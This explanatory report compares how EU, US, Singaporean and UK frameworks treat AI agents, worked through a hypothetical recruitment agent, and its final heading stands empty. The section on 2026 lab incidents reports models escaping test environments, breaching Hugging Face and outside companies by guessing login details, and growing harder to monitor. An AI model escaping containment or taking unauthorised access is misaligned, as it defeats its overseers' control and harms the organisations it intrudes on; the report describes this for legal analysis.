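# Obligations for AI agents under different national governance frameworks

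## AI agents and the frameworks that govern them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans towards a goal and acts through software tools over several steps, without human approval of each one. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, update databases and make payments. Governments have begun to set expectations for agents, mostly through rules written for AI in general or for no particular technology. The European Union has a binding statute, the AI Act. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Singapore issued a voluntary framework specifically for agents in January 2026, and regulators in the United Kingdom apply existing law. A company that runs the same agent in all four places must satisfy, or at least consider, four sets of expectations that differ in legal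 force, vocabulary and aim.

### What makes a system an agent

A chatbot takes a message and returns text. It may reason at length first, but nothing else changes until a person reads the text and acts on it. An agent usually runs on the same kind of language model, with more software around it.

There is no generally agreed definition of an agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and instead lists common features, which are some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps towards a goal set by the user. Its list of components is more useful. A simple language model application has the model itself, written instructions that fix its role and limits, and often a memory of earlier exchanges. An agent can also plan, meaning the model outputs a series of steps for a task.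 It has tools, the software through which it searches the web, writes to a database or makes a payment, and it communicates with those tools and with other agents through protocols, which are shared formats such as the Model Context Protocol. IMDA's May 2026 version added controls and logging to the core components, so access restrictions and activity records now count as parts of an agent.

In a hypothetical example, a software vendor builds a recruitment agent on a general-purpose AI model (one able to perform many different tasks) that another company trained. The vendor sells the agent to an employer with offices in the EU, Singapore, the UK and the US. The agent reads applications, searches the employer's records, ranks the candidates, books interviews with the strongest and sends rejections to the rest. The employer's staff set the goal, such as a shortlist of eight for an accounts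 post, and see the outcome, but they do not approve each email.

The agent opens an application and searches the records for the candidate's name. The search returns two people, so the agent searches again by email address, finds an old file, takes it into account and moves the candidate up the ranking. It then requests a slot in a manager's calendar, finds the slot taken, tries the next day and sends the invitation. Each request to outside software is a tool call, and the ordered sequence of steps in one task is the agent's execution path. This path depends on what each tool returns and is not written in advance.

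A chatbot using the same model could have produced the same ranking, but a recruiter would then have read it, perhaps noticed that the old file belonged to someone else, and decided what to send. The agent can send a rejection to a qualified candidate before anyone at the employer has looked at it. The mistake may have occurred several steps earlier, in the record search, and the ranking and email may have been reasonable given what the search returned.

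IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space" from its "autonomy". Action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to pursue its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. A recruitment agent that plans its own work but can only read files and draft emails has high autonomy and a small action-space. One that follows a fixed script but can send rejections has low autonomy and a larger action-space, and it may well be more dangerous for candidates. According to IMDA, most business deployments mix fixed rules with some autonomy. The distinction is harder to apply to computer-use agents, a newer type whose main tool is a whole computer and browser. They can click and type wherever a person could, so nobody has drawn up a list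 of their possible actions.

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At one end a person approves every action, and at the other a person only observes, perhaps with an audit afterwards. A system that needs approval for every action falls outside the definition given above and is closer to a drafting tool. The interesting legal problems begin once people stop checking each step, and IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale.

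The vendor could also split the work among several agents that pass tasks or information to one another in a multi-agent system. One agent might screen applications and send its results to another that books interviews. Alternatively, a supervising agent might call on specialist agents as needed, or several agents might work at once and hand tasks over when necessary. Splitting the work lets the vendor give each agent narrower permissions. For example, the scheduling agent doesn't need to open medical notes in a personnel file. But it also means more handovers between agents. IMDA added a discussion of systemic and multi-agent risks only in the May revision.

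### Law, guidance, frameworks and standards

People in the field use "framework" for documents that differ greatly in what happens to someone who ignores them.

Binding law applies whether or not a company has agreed to it. Under the AI Act, most breaches by companies that make or use AI systems carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum rises to €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which may cost a vendor with one product more than the fine would. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act so that "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category, now face a maximum of the fixed amount or the turnover percentage, whichever is lower, for most breaches.

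A voluntary framework carries no penalty of its own, so an employer that ignores NIST's framework breaks no law by doing so. Consequences can still follow if a large customer writes the framework into a contract or a public buyer makes it a condition of a tender. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may also consider what careful companies were doing, and a well-known framework is obvious evidence of that.

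Guidance from a regulator is different because the body that issues it also enforces the law behind it. For example, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the UK, sets out what it expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy agentic products in financial services. Departing from such guidance is not in itself an offence, but if the matter reaches a tribunal, a firm that has done so is relying on the tribunal to read the underlying rules more leniently than the regulator does.

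Technical standards are specifications written by standards bodies. Companies are normally free to ignore them, but legislators can attach a legal advantage to following them. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal duty. A company that ignores the standard may still comply, but it has to demonstrate this itself. The AI Act also encourages codes of practice, but the European Union stated in 2026 that these have "limited legal effect" and give no such presumption.

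A document's category can change. A voluntary document becomes binding between two companies once they sign a contract that incorporates it, and a standard gains legal effect when a notice in the EU's Official Journal cites it. The legal force of a provision therefore depends on the company and the date.

| Instrument | Issuer and date | Legal force | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
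| AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | European Parliament and Council, 13 June 2024 | Binding law | Partly applicable; high-risk duties postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | NIST, 26 January 2023 | Voluntary framework | Under revision; version 1.0 still current |
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | IMDA, 22 January 2026 | Voluntary framework | Version 1.5 of 20 May 2026, updated 5 June |
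| Existing UK law | Parliament; the regulators add statements on agents | Binding law, with guidance on how it applies | No general AI statute |

### The EU AI Act and its moving dates

The AI Act classifies AI systems by their intended use. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems come next and carry the Act's fullest set of duties; the Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs for recruitment. Limited-risk systems carry lighter duties, and most of the remaining systems carry few or none. Autonomy does not determine the level, so a simple program that ranks applicants and a sophisticated agent that ranks them and then writes to them have the same risk level, because both are used to select people for jobs.

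Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses an AI system in its own work. In the simplest reading of the recruitment example, the vendor is the provider of the agent, the employer is the deployer, and a third company is the provider of the underlying model. The Act can also apply to a vendor outside Europe because, according to the law firm Cooley, its rules apply globally to those who place AI on the EU market.

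The Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies in every member state without national legislation. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates, and those dates have changed. Eight of the nine prohibitions and a duty on staff training have applied since 2 February 2025. Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models followed on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Act's transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with a machine, also began on 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content. The ninth prohibition, which the 2026 amendment added, took effect the same day. It covers AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

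The high-risk duties were also due in August 2026. On 8 July, the EU's legislators adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. It postpones the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those used in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. The EU said it postponed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise compliance were not ready on time.

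The postponed duties include human oversight, automatic record-keeping, risk management and accuracy, the parts of the Act most relevant to a system that acts by itself. No company has yet had to meet these duties and no authority has enforced them, so for at least another year, any account of how they work for agents will be an interpretation of the text.

Under the new regulation, a provider that has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before the relevant date can also keep selling units of the same type and model without the new duties. This exemption ends if the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The recruitment vendor could in principle start selling in November 2027 and stay outside the high-risk regime, but vendors revise agents so often that I doubt many would keep the exemption for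 long.

The employer must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The 2026 amendment loosened this requirement by stating that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. If the vendor added a feature that inferred a candidate's emotions from an interview video, the vendor and the employer would immediately have to consider whether the workplace prohibition covered it.

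The amended Act gives the AI Office, a body within the Commission, exclusive power to supervise AI systems when the same company or corporate group provides the system and made its underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions. National authorities generally supervise other systems. Our vendor bought its model from an unrelated company, so national authorities would supervise the agent and the Commission would supervise the model. If a model company sold its own recruitment agent, the AI Office would supervise both.

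The 2024 Act does not define an agent. The amendment adds the term "Agentic AI" in a new Annex XIV, but only in a list of codes for the kinds of system an assessment body is competent to examine. The entry creates no duty for anyone who builds or uses an agent. Its place in the list is not very clear, because it falls under emerging technologies "not covered by other codes", yet an agent that runs on a general-purpose model also fits the separate code for generative AI.

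### NIST's framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released on 26 January 2023, starts from how an organisation handles risk, whereas the AI Act starts from how a system is used. The framework is voluntary and meant for anyone who designs, develops, uses or evaluates AI. It has four functions.

The Govern function covers an organisation's policies, its lines of responsibility and whether staff feel able to raise problems. An employer that uses an AI recruitment agent, for example, would name the person responsible for it. Under Map, the employer would describe the agent's setting, including whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it would test and track the agent, for instance by regularly comparing rejection rates between groups of applicants. Under Manage, it would decide how to respond to the results, and might fix the agent, narrow its role or withdraw it. NIST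 divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each a short statement of an outcome. It sets no threshold that an agent must pass and leaves the organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

This generality has kept the document usable for three years while the technology changed almost completely, but it also means the framework contains little about tool calls or permissions. NIST published a supplement on generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note on critical infrastructure in April 2026. It is working on standards for agents separately.

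NIST is revising its main framework, the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), but had not published a new version by early December 2026. A notice in the online edition gives part of the background: in July 2025 the White House instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these deletions specifically concerns agents. Removing the references to diversity, equity and inclusion could affect a company that relied on the framework's wording when it tested a hiring tool for bias, though US anti-discrimination law still applies to the employer.

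On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. NIST's retitled topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. Anyone comparing American documents by keyword will have to search for both terms.

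### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's framework is the only one of the four instruments written specifically for AI agents. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The framework extends a general AI framework that Singapore introduced in 2020. Like NIST's document, it is not binding, but an employer in Singapore that disregards it must still obey the country's data protection and employment law.

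The framework has four dimensions. An organisation should first assess and bound the risks by choosing suitable uses and limiting the agent's tools, data and autonomy at the planning stage. It should make humans meaningfully accountable, with a clear division of responsibility and human approval at significant points in a task. It should put technical controls and processes in place, from design through testing to monitoring in use. Finally, it should enable end users to take responsibility by telling them what the agent can do and training them to supervise it. For the recruitment agent, this advice leads quickly to specific decisions, such as whether the agent may send rejections or only prepare them, and which records it may search. NIST's functions would lead a diligent employer to the same decisions, but less directly.

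Four months later IMDA published version 1.5, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It added system complexity and third-party products to the factors in a risk assessment, and separated platform providers from the companies that build applications on their platforms. It also recommended that organisations monitor how often human reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond. These measures can reveal reviewers who approve everything within seconds and so are probably not checking the agent's work. The case studies, from companies such as Google, Workday and the bank OCBC, illustrate practice but don't test whether it works. IMDA calls the framework a living document, so an employer that cites it in a contract should give the version number.

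### The United Kingdom's reliance on existing law

The UK has no general statute on AI. Its regulators apply the laws they already enforce, and four of them coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the data protection regulator (ICO) and Ofcom, which oversees communications and online safety. In March 2026, the forum published *The Future of Agentic AI*, a foresight paper meant to stimulate debate. *Exploring risk and regulatory remits in the emerging landscape of agentic AI*, a commentary on the paper by the law firm Ashurst, reports that all four regulators believe existing legal frameworks apply to agents and expect businesses to adapt their governance accordingly.

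In the autumn, the regulators became more specific but focused on the narrower subject of personal AI agents, which individuals use for their own affairs. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, explains how current law applies to these agents. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers, setting out the regulators' expectations of firms that bring such products to market. The FCA published its page on financial services a week later.

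The British approach has the advantage that its duties are already in force, while the EU's most relevant ones are a year away. The British duties also apply whether or not a product counts as an agent. An employer that rejects candidates unlawfully is liable under the Equality Act 2010 whether a person, a spreadsheet or an agent made the selection. But it is hard to work out what the duties require of a particular system. The autumn statements cover personal agents and financial products, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Equality Act, is not a member of the forum. The employer's London office would have to piece together its obligations from equality law, data protection law and whatever each regulator has published on hiring.

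## Which agents fall under the rules

The employer in the recruitment example first needs to know which rules apply to its agent. In the EU this takes several steps, because the AI Act sets duties for AI systems and general-purpose AI models but has no separate category for agents. An agent falls under the Act if it meets one of those definitions, and how strict the duties are then depends mostly on the purpose its provider intended.

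### Whether an agent is an AI system

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with varying levels of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. The system must also infer from its input which outputs to produce, "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", that can influence a physical or virtual environment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines each clause of this definition and concludes that an agent meets them all. The autonomy clause covers everything from an agent that needs confirmation for each action to one that runs alone, and the adaptiveness clause covers an agent that builds up a memory or changes its behaviour after feedback.

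The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the existing definitions are sufficient to cover agents, so the rules for systems and models apply to them too. It says an agent "typically" contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it has some form of interface, but it won't be more precise because people use the word "agent" for such different things.

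The definition's four examples of outputs fit agents less neatly. All are things that software produces for somebody to read or use, whereas sending a rejection email is an act. A strict reader could argue that legislators had in mind software that informs people, but "such as" leaves the list open. The model also never sends the email itself. It generates a tool call, a piece of structured text that ordinary software then carries out. That text is an output on any reading, and it influences a virtual environment as soon as the software executes it. Nannini and colleagues also rely on the clause about influence, which they think captures exactly what separates an agent from a model that only writes. The argument matters little for the recruitment agent, since choosing whom to reject is a decision, which the definition lists as an output.

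Some software falls outside the rules. A script that rejects every applicant without a required licence is not an AI system, because it applies a condition that a person wrote and infers nothing. The employer is still responsible for it under discrimination law. If the vendor adds a language model to read the applications, the script becomes part of an AI system.

### The list of high-risk uses

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or its intended purpose may appear in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the listed uses within each area count. The Commission can change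 the list by a delegated act, a measure that amends part of a law without a new vote on the whole law.

Point 4(a) of the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Many other business agents are not on the list. Nannini and colleagues sorted common agents by what they do, which systems they connect to and whose rights they affect. A coding agent or a sales agent is mainly subject to the Act's transparency duties. So is a customer service agent that issues refunds, unless a company builds it into credit or insurance decisions. An accounting agent that pays invoices becomes high-risk if it starts judging whether individuals are creditworthy.

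The list in Annex III is based on harm to people in certain areas of life and takes little account of how much an agent can do. A coding agent with permission to delete a company's customer database could cause serious damage without being covered by the list. It would still have to comply with the prohibitions, and the Commission notes that the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people may require safeguards in an agent's design.

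The most detailed official reading of these rules is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft on 19 May, more than three months late. Consultation ran until 23 July, a month longer than first announced, and the Commission's web page for the document, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still describes it as a draft. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says there is no formal timetable for adoption. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects a final version before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Jones Day expects national authorities to use it as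 their benchmark, so a vendor that departs from it should be ready to explain why.

Agent vendors often bring up human involvement, but the European Commission states in the draft's chapter on Annex III that it doesn't affect whether a system's purpose is on the list. A vendor can't take a ranking agent out of the high-risk category by having a recruiter approve each email. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so the presence of oversight is no evidence that a system belongs in another category.

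### Exemptions, and several agents treated as one

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system whose purpose is on the list if the system meets any one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for a later assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself, writes down its reasons and registers the system in an EU database before release. Authorities can ask for the written reasons and fine a provider that misclassified its system to escape the duties.

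The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work. The recruitment agent does this when it ranks candidates, so it is high-risk no matter how its vendor describes the ranking.

The draft's recruitment examples show where the Commission would draw the line for simpler tools.

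| What the system does | Position in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Organises the contents of CVs in a searchable database | Exempt |
| Checks a professional licence against an official register | Exempt |
| Proposes interview times and sends reminders | Exempt |
| Writes a job description from requirements a recruiter has set | Exempt |
| Sets the requirements itself | High-risk |
| Searches online profiles and draws up a shortlist | High-risk |
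| Ranks applicants, with recruiters free to override the ranking | High-risk |

The rows differ in whether the output materially influences a decision about a person. The ranking tool stays high-risk even though the recruiter can override it, because its scores are a main input to the decision. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) warns that the result of this test may depend on how an employer actually uses a tool. Software sold as decision support can drive the outcome when it filters thousands of applications at an early stage.

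The draft treats several systems as a single AI system when they work together and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The Commission extends this principle to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, and parts that would be exempt on their own then lose the exemption. If the recruitment vendor split its product into a screening agent and a scheduling agent that worked together in this way, the high-risk duties would apply to both, even though an agent that only schedules interviews looks exempt in the table.

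The scope of this exemption is unclear because the draft contains two versions of the rule. Paragraph 76 keeps the exemption for procedural functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the examination of an individual case. Paragraph 90 excludes any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", whatever its influence or purpose. Read literally, paragraph 90 would make the scheduling agent high-risk just because it works alongside the screening agent. But hasty drafting is a likely explanation, since paragraph 90 also refers back to paragraph 72, which deals with a different subject, and the milder reading fits the rest of the chapter better. Until the Commission corrects the text, a vendor that wants the exemption would be safer selling the scheduler as an independent product that receives names but no scores.

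### A purpose fixed before the tasks are known

Everything so far depends on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends for it, as shown by the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider has to judge this before putting the system on the market, which is easy for an agent that only handles recruitment.

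Suppose instead that a vendor sells a general office agent with access to email, files and a calendar. On Monday a manager has it summarise meeting minutes. On Tuesday the manager uploads 200 job applications and tells it to write to the weakest candidates. The agent's software is identical on both days, but only Tuesday's task is on the Annex III list. The vendor had to classify the agent months earlier, without knowing about either task.

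Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. DLA Piper thinks this standard may be hard to meet, since many providers of general tools openly advertise them for human resources, recruitment and legal research.

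DLA Piper starts from the view that the user defines a general tool's intended purpose, because the user decides what to do with it. That is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention and documents. A user who uses an ordinary tool for a high-risk purpose may take on a provider's duties under Article 25, but this adds a new responsible party and doesn't change what the first provider intended.

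The office agent's vendor can therefore exclude recruitment and every other Annex III use in all its materials. Tuesday's task would then fall outside the intended purpose and be what the Act calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The same agent doing the same work would be in intended use or misuse depending on what its vendor published.

If the vendor of a general agent accepts the high-risk category, it has to show that the agent is fit for every high-risk use its materials leave open, which might include marking exams, assessing credit and screening benefit claims. A vendor can test a recruitment agent for bias on past job applications, but an equivalent test is hard to imagine for a general agent whose future uses are unknown. Most vendors of general agents will probably exclude high-risk uses in their materials instead. Responsibility for those uses will then pass to employers, many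 of whom won't have read the exclusions.

A planning agent complicates this further, because the manager might ask it only to clear the hiring backlog by Friday, and its plan might include ranking the candidates even though neither the vendor nor the manager specified a ranking. Paragraph 12 covers how a provider describes its product but not technical limits, so a vendor with consistent paperwork could stay outside the high-risk category even if its agent readily ranks applicants. Blocking the agent from evaluating job applicants would be better evidence of the vendor's intention than its marketing material, but the Commission has not made such a block a condition for staying outside the category.

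Nannini and colleagues instead advise providers to begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This is sound for an agent with a fixed set of tools, because the inventory shows which laws each action could trigger, but it works less well for a computer-use agent, which can reach anything a browser can. The draft's presumption deals effectively with a vendor that benefits from vagueness, but it does much less about a task that nobody foresaw when the vendor wrote the documents.

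### What other governments look at

Other governments' frameworks depend less on how a vendor described an agent before release. NIST's framework has no legal classes, so a vendor's description cannot determine an agent's class. An employer following the framework would reassess the office agent when the agent began to screen applicants, because the people affected and the possible harms would have changed.

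Under Singapore's framework, organisations assess an agent's risk by factors such as which data and systems it can reach, whether its actions can be reversed and how much autonomy it has. Two agents that serve the same purpose can therefore carry different risks, although both would fall in the same class under the AI Act. An organisation can repeat the assessment whenever it adds a tool. The weakness is that two careful companies could assess the same agent differently without either being clearly wrong.

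In the UK, the question of when to classify an agent hardly arises. Data protection law applies once the office agent processes applicants' details, and equality law applies when the employer rejects someone. The vendor's intentions are largely irrelevant to the employer's liability. But nobody has to certify the agent beforehand, so the law may have no effect until a rejected candidate complains.

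South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU model. Its "high-impact" category covers AI systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields, including hiring and loan screening. The recruitment agent would very probably qualify. As in the EU, the field of use matters more than whether the system acts through tools.

Colorado's 2024 statute, Senate Bill 24-205, defined its scope by a system's role in a decision. It covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as employment, lending or housing. An office agent would therefore come into scope when it started to screen job applicants. The legislature postponed the statute in 2025, before it took effect, so an employer in Colorado should check the text now in force before relying on this test.

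China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The measures would cover a shopping agent for consumers but probably not an employer's internal recruitment agent, though data protection law would still govern automated decisions about the applicants. The measures predate the spread of agents, so they are only a starting point for determining how Chinese law treats an agent.

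### Duties on the underlying model

The EU has a second layer of rules that applies regardless of the finished agent's intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues treat an agent and its underlying model as two regulated objects, each with its own duties.

The heaviest model duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect the EU as a whole. A model enters this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations of computation, or if the Commission designates it. Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation, and according to the Commission a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Autonomy can therefore affect how a model is classified, although it does not affect how the finished agent is classified. For example, the Commission could designate a model trained with less computation because it was unusually good at working alone with tools,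 while an agent built on that model remained outside the high-risk category.

Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns this duty into specific measures, several of which concern a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the two companies committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

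None of this replaces the rules for systems. For example, testing whether a model could attack computer networks does not show whether a recruitment agent treats older applicants fairly. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security, and the Act's Advisory Forum met on 16 November and discussed agents as a possible subject for its future work.

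### The research exemption and the 2026 incidents

The model rules have already prompted a dispute over whether they cover agents that no customer was using. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after finding information online and guessing login details.

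All of these events happened during tests, and Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development until a system or model is on the market or in service. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the laboratories' testing.

The structure of the Act supports them. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described it to Soares as "product legislation", built around placing things on the market and putting them into service. The AI Office's strongest powers also concern market access. It can restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, but these powers do little about a model that was never for sale. Even Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act and believes the legal powers are adequate, spoke of restricting or recalling dangerous models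 "placed on the EU market".

The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 of the Act gives this view some support. It requires these providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use, and the word "development" would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act required about an earlier incident in May, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. If a reporting duty covered that incident, the Commission must not think the exemption covers all testing.

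Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but it fits this case badly. Although Hugging Face is a real-world system, the exception is meant for planned trials outside the laboratory, not an escape from a closed test. The Commission probably has a better argument about risk assessment. Under this argument, the violation would be the provider's failure to properly assess and contain a model it was developing, and need not be the breach itself. People familiar with the Commission's thinking have suggested this argument, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

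That argument is strongest if the model was already on the EU market when the incident happened, since its provider then clearly had duties relating to it, and weaker if the model existed only inside the laboratory. A provider could reply that Article 55 covers risks from developing a model that it later releases, and that an abandoned experiment never came under the Act. Gori sees no clear consensus, and the wording can support either position.

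The Commission has so far only requested information. OpenAI and Anthropic initially provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests for information by mid-October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report this. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests to leading providers dealt with security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how customers use models.

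In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment and its security and safety practices. The answer about the EU could matter a good deal, because the duty concerns risks to the Union, and an intrusion confined to American companies would make a weaker case. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

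On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Two days later, Stanciuc reported a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the answers. A finding against either company could bring a fine of up to 3% of its yearly sales. The timing may give the companies another defence, since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach before the Commission's power to enforce the model duties began on 2 August.

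## Who answers for what an agent does

Suppose the recruitment agent rejects a qualified candidate because of another person's file. A database supplier's search tool returned the wrong file, and the model, which another company trained, did not detect the mismatch. The vendor had built the agent to act on search results without checking them. The employer had switched on automatic rejections, and a recruiter had typed in the goal. All five contributed to the mistake, though none intended it.

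A regulator and the candidate would examine this chain for different reasons. The regulator enforces duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as testing or supervising an agent, and can fine a company that neglected them even if nobody was harmed. The candidate wants compensation and has to show that somebody is liable for the loss. Breaking a regulatory duty doesn't always make a company liable for compensation, and a company that follows every regulation can still lose a lawsuit.

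### Duties along the chain in the EU

The AI Act gives the vendor the longest list of duties for a high-risk agent. As the provider, the vendor must manage the agent's risks, write the technical documentation, design the agent so that people can oversee it, and assess its compliance before the first sale. The employer, as the deployer, must follow the vendor's instructions, appoint competent people to supervise the agent, monitor it in use, and retain the logs it controls. This division is sensible because only the vendor can redesign the agent and only the employer sees it handle real applications. Both sets of duties apply to recruitment systems from December 2027.

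The model company is further from the hiring decision. Since August 2025 it has had to give companies that build on its model enough documentation to understand the model's abilities and limits. The Act does not require it to test whether a vendor's recruitment agent treats applicants fairly.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies tools or components for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This duty does not cover suppliers who release tools to the public under a free and open-source licence, which is how developers share many connectors for agents. It is unclear whether the duty covers a tool that the employer connects after the sale, since the vendor may not know the tool exists.

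The recruiter has no separate duties as a deployer because they work under the employer's authority. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. A job-seeker whose own agent sends out applications is therefore not a deployer, and the duties fall on the companies behind that agent.

### How a deployer takes on a provider's duties

Under Article 25(1), a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations. The employer could put its own name or trademark on the vendor's recruitment agent, although the two companies may divide the resulting duties differently by contract. It could make a substantial modification to the agent, for example by retraining the ranking on its own past hires, provided the agent remains high-risk. Or it could change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it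 becomes high-risk. This resembles the case of the general office agent whose user asks it to rank job applicants.

The original vendor then stops being the provider of that system. It must still cooperate with the new provider and supply the information and technical access needed for compliance. But Article 25(2) releases a vendor from this duty if it clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one. The employer would then have to document and assess an agent whose model and internal instructions it cannot inspect, with no right to the vendor's help. Its only realistic option would be to stop using the agent for recruitment, a result legislators may well have wanted.

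The wording of the third situation fits agents poorly. The provider's documents determine a system's intended purpose, and a manager who uploads 200 applications for ranking does not change those documents. But if the provision covered only changes to the documents, it would hardly ever apply to a deployer, so using the system for a new purpose must sometimes be enough. The provision much more clearly covers an employer that ranks every applicant this way for a year than a manager who tries it once. It is harder still to apply when the agent adds the ranking to its own plan, because Article 25 assumes that a person or company made the change, and the employer could reply that it only asked the agent to reduce the backlog.

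### Dividing the work inside and outside an organisation

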